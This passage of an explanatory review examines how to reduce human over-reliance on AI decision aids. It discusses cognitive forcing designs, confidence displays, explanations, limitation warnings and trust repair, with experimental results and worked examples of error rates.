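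### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another measure is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the aid's, as some of the soldier-detection experiments did. This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance of advice at the moment of decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

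In the best-known test with AI, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

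When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing design. The table includes every wrong choice of the ingredient to remove, even those that differed from the AI's. Its middle column is estimated from the other two.

| Design | Errors when AI was wrong | Errors when AI was right | All errors |
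|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51% | About 60% | 58% |
| Suggestion at once | 92% | About 28% | 44% |
| Forcing design | 73% | About 33% | 43% |

The forcing designs therefore reduced over-reliance without significantly changing total errors. They also seem to have made people reject more good suggestions, although rounding and chance could account for part of the 5-point rise. If the rise is real, the designs would reduce total errors only with an AI that was right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time and the same error rates, total errors would rise from 34% to 37%.

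The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted the AI more or liked the system better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might choose the wrong system.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy effortful thinking chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11% of the time with cognitive forcing and 2% without it. For the other participants, the rates were 6% and 3%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups gained by similar amounts on the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove.

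*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tests the answer-first method by itself in a more recent randomised experiment with trainee teachers. Judging a classroom scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation helped mainly when the recommendation was wrong. Participants who saw a wrong recommendation first did worse than people with no AI. Participants given correct recommendations did better than people with no AI, whether they saw the recommendation before or after making their own judgment. This result is more encouraging than that of the meal experiment because it suggests that people who answer first can keep most of the benefit of good advice.

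Forcing methods do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. People's own first answers in that task may be little better than guesses, so they have little reason to doubt the AI when it disagrees.

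Making people wait for the aid's advice, or answer before seeing it, also takes time. A 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to 1,000 cases, and people who answer first must do the whole job by hand. An organisation could reduce the delay by asking for a first answer only in high-risk cases or in a random sample, but the benefit would also be smaller.

### Showing how sure the aid is

If users knew which pieces of advice were doubtful, they could check those and accept the rest. A graded alarm, which has more than one level, is a simple way to tell them.

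Recall the airport software whose 590 alarms included only 95 true ones. Suppose it gave a red alarm when its evidence was very strong and an amber one otherwise. If the evidence follows the usual normal curves, the threshold for red could divide the same 590 alarms like this:

| Alarm | Explosives | Harmless | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 76 | 50 | 60% |
| Amber | 19 | 445 | 4% |

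The software detects no more explosives than before, but an officer can now search the red bags first and most thoroughly. However, she may start to ignore the amber bags, which still contain a fifth of the explosives the software finds.

People do not always use such information. In the coloured-dot experiments, showing participants numbers for the strength of the aid's evidence had no detectable benefit. In the meal experiment, participants who saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" whenever the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than those who saw only an explanation.

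*Engaging with AI* (2025) measured how often people followed an AI when it was right compared with when it was wrong, before and after adding various aids to judgment. Showing the AI's confidence increased this difference significantly, whereas visual explanations increased it only slightly. Practice may have contributed, because the same people worked first without the aids and then with them, but practice alone would not explain why showing confidence helped more. People still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

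A confidence figure must also be accurate to be useful. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable figures are harder to compute for language models than for earlier systems that made simple predictions. A figure of 95% on answers that are right 70% of the time would encourage people to stop checking answers they should check.

### Giving reasons

Explanations are meant to help people find the flaw in wrong advice, but many people may not read them closely enough. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, which would make wrong advice more persuasive. In the 2003 soldier-detection studies, explaining why a detector might err increased trust in it even when the extra trust was unwarranted.

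Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how much work it saves. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. If an aid states that a contract has no cancellation clause, a list of the contract's section headings makes that quick to check, but a page arguing that a company is a bad investment may take as long to assess as the company's accounts.

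In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes or risk of reoffending with an AI's help, and some also received analyses written by a language model. The analyses did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, perhaps because they gave participants more to read but no quick way to check the AI's prediction.

Another approach is to explain an AI's weaknesses before people use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) with 418 people in the UK who had no medical expertise. Participants judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a score for how dependable the assessment was and a map of the areas that had influenced it.

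Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples, one saw examples in which the AI was confident, one saw examples in which it was unconfident, and one saw an example of each. The last group also saw an example of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

Only this warning about limitations had a reliable effect. Compared with showing no examples, it changed how closely people's ratings of individual assessments matched the AI's performance, but the effect was small and depended on the measure of performance. The warning had no lasting effect on a general trust questionnaire once Ventura and colleagues accounted for differences between participants. They also did not find that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

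The set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the introductions added about 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how good the AI was, but much of the 31% may come from how calibration is calculated. If everyone gave a rating of 70% whatever they saw, people whose AI was right in 70% of cases would look better calibrated than people whose AI was right in 50%. In the raw ratings, which don't have this problem, the set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

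The study shows that a warning can slightly change what people think of an AI. It did not test whether a warning changes how they use it, because participants rated the AI but never had to decide what to do about a lesion.

### Repairing trust after an error

Users may abandon a good aid after one mistake. In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) describes trust repair as the phase in which a machine acts to restore a person's lost trust, and stresses that the aim should be calibrated trust, not the highest possible trust. An apology or an explanation might help.

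An apology for an aid's error can help or harm, depending on whether the aid is more reliable than the operator. Suppose an operator gets 90% of cases right alone and uses an aid only if she thinks it will do better. After the aid makes an error, she lowers her estimate of its reliability from 95% to about 86% and switches it off. An apology persuades her to switch it back on. She then gets five more cases in 100 right if the aid is actually 95% reliable, but ten more wrong if it is only 80% reliable. The same apology could have either effect, and it would look equally successful on a trust questionnaire.

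An explanation can be more useful if it indicates when the aid is likely to fail again. Suppose the 95% reliable aid makes five errors in every 100 images, four of them on the ten images with heavy shadows. An operator who knows this can judge those ten herself and follow the aid on the rest. If she is still 90% accurate on shadowed images, she will make about two errors in 100, compared with five if she always followed the aid and ten if she never did. Her average trust rating might not change, because her trust in the aid has fallen for the shadowed images and recovered for the others.

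Correcting an error does not necessarily restore trust. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan university courses with a simulated human adviser. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but those who saw the adviser overlook an invalid course before the mistake was corrected trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use them again. When an AI visibly helped correct the mistake, trust in the AI did not rise.

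The adviser may have deserved to lose trust, since an adviser who needs correction is less dependable than one who doesn't. The lack of extra credit for the AI could lead to under-reliance, although the participants received only the final advice and did not choose whether to use the AI.

### Do the benefits last outside the laboratory?

Almost all of this evidence comes from short experiments. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*) reviewed 96 publications that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do. They counted 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. Only eight of the laboratory studies reported recruiting experts, compared with 29 that recruited students.

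The search ended in November 2022 and covered only studies that compared trust with a system's actual ability, so it could have missed field tests of other measures. But the later experiments described here were also short. Participants spent an average of 34 minutes on the skin-lesion study, and the meal experiment took about 15 minutes.

Several of these measures could become less effective over time. People who must answer first on every case may start entering hasty answers just to see the aid's, and would then lose the benefit while still spending some of the extra time and effort. The effect of seeing failures in training may fade after months of correct advice. A stated reliability figure may become wrong when the aid's software or the cases it handles change. But people may also get faster at checking with practice, so forcing and explanations would take less time and effort.

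The Swedish mammography trial is the closest to a field test because it took place in ordinary clinical work, but it was not designed to show whether radiologists followed wrong advice less often.

Field tests are difficult partly because good aids rarely fail, but researchers could get results sooner by planting failures. An airport can send test bags through a scanner with the software's alarm switched off, and a clinic could mix old scans with known outcomes into a radiologist's daily work. The planted cases would have to be rare, because people who saw them often would learn to expect the aid to fail.
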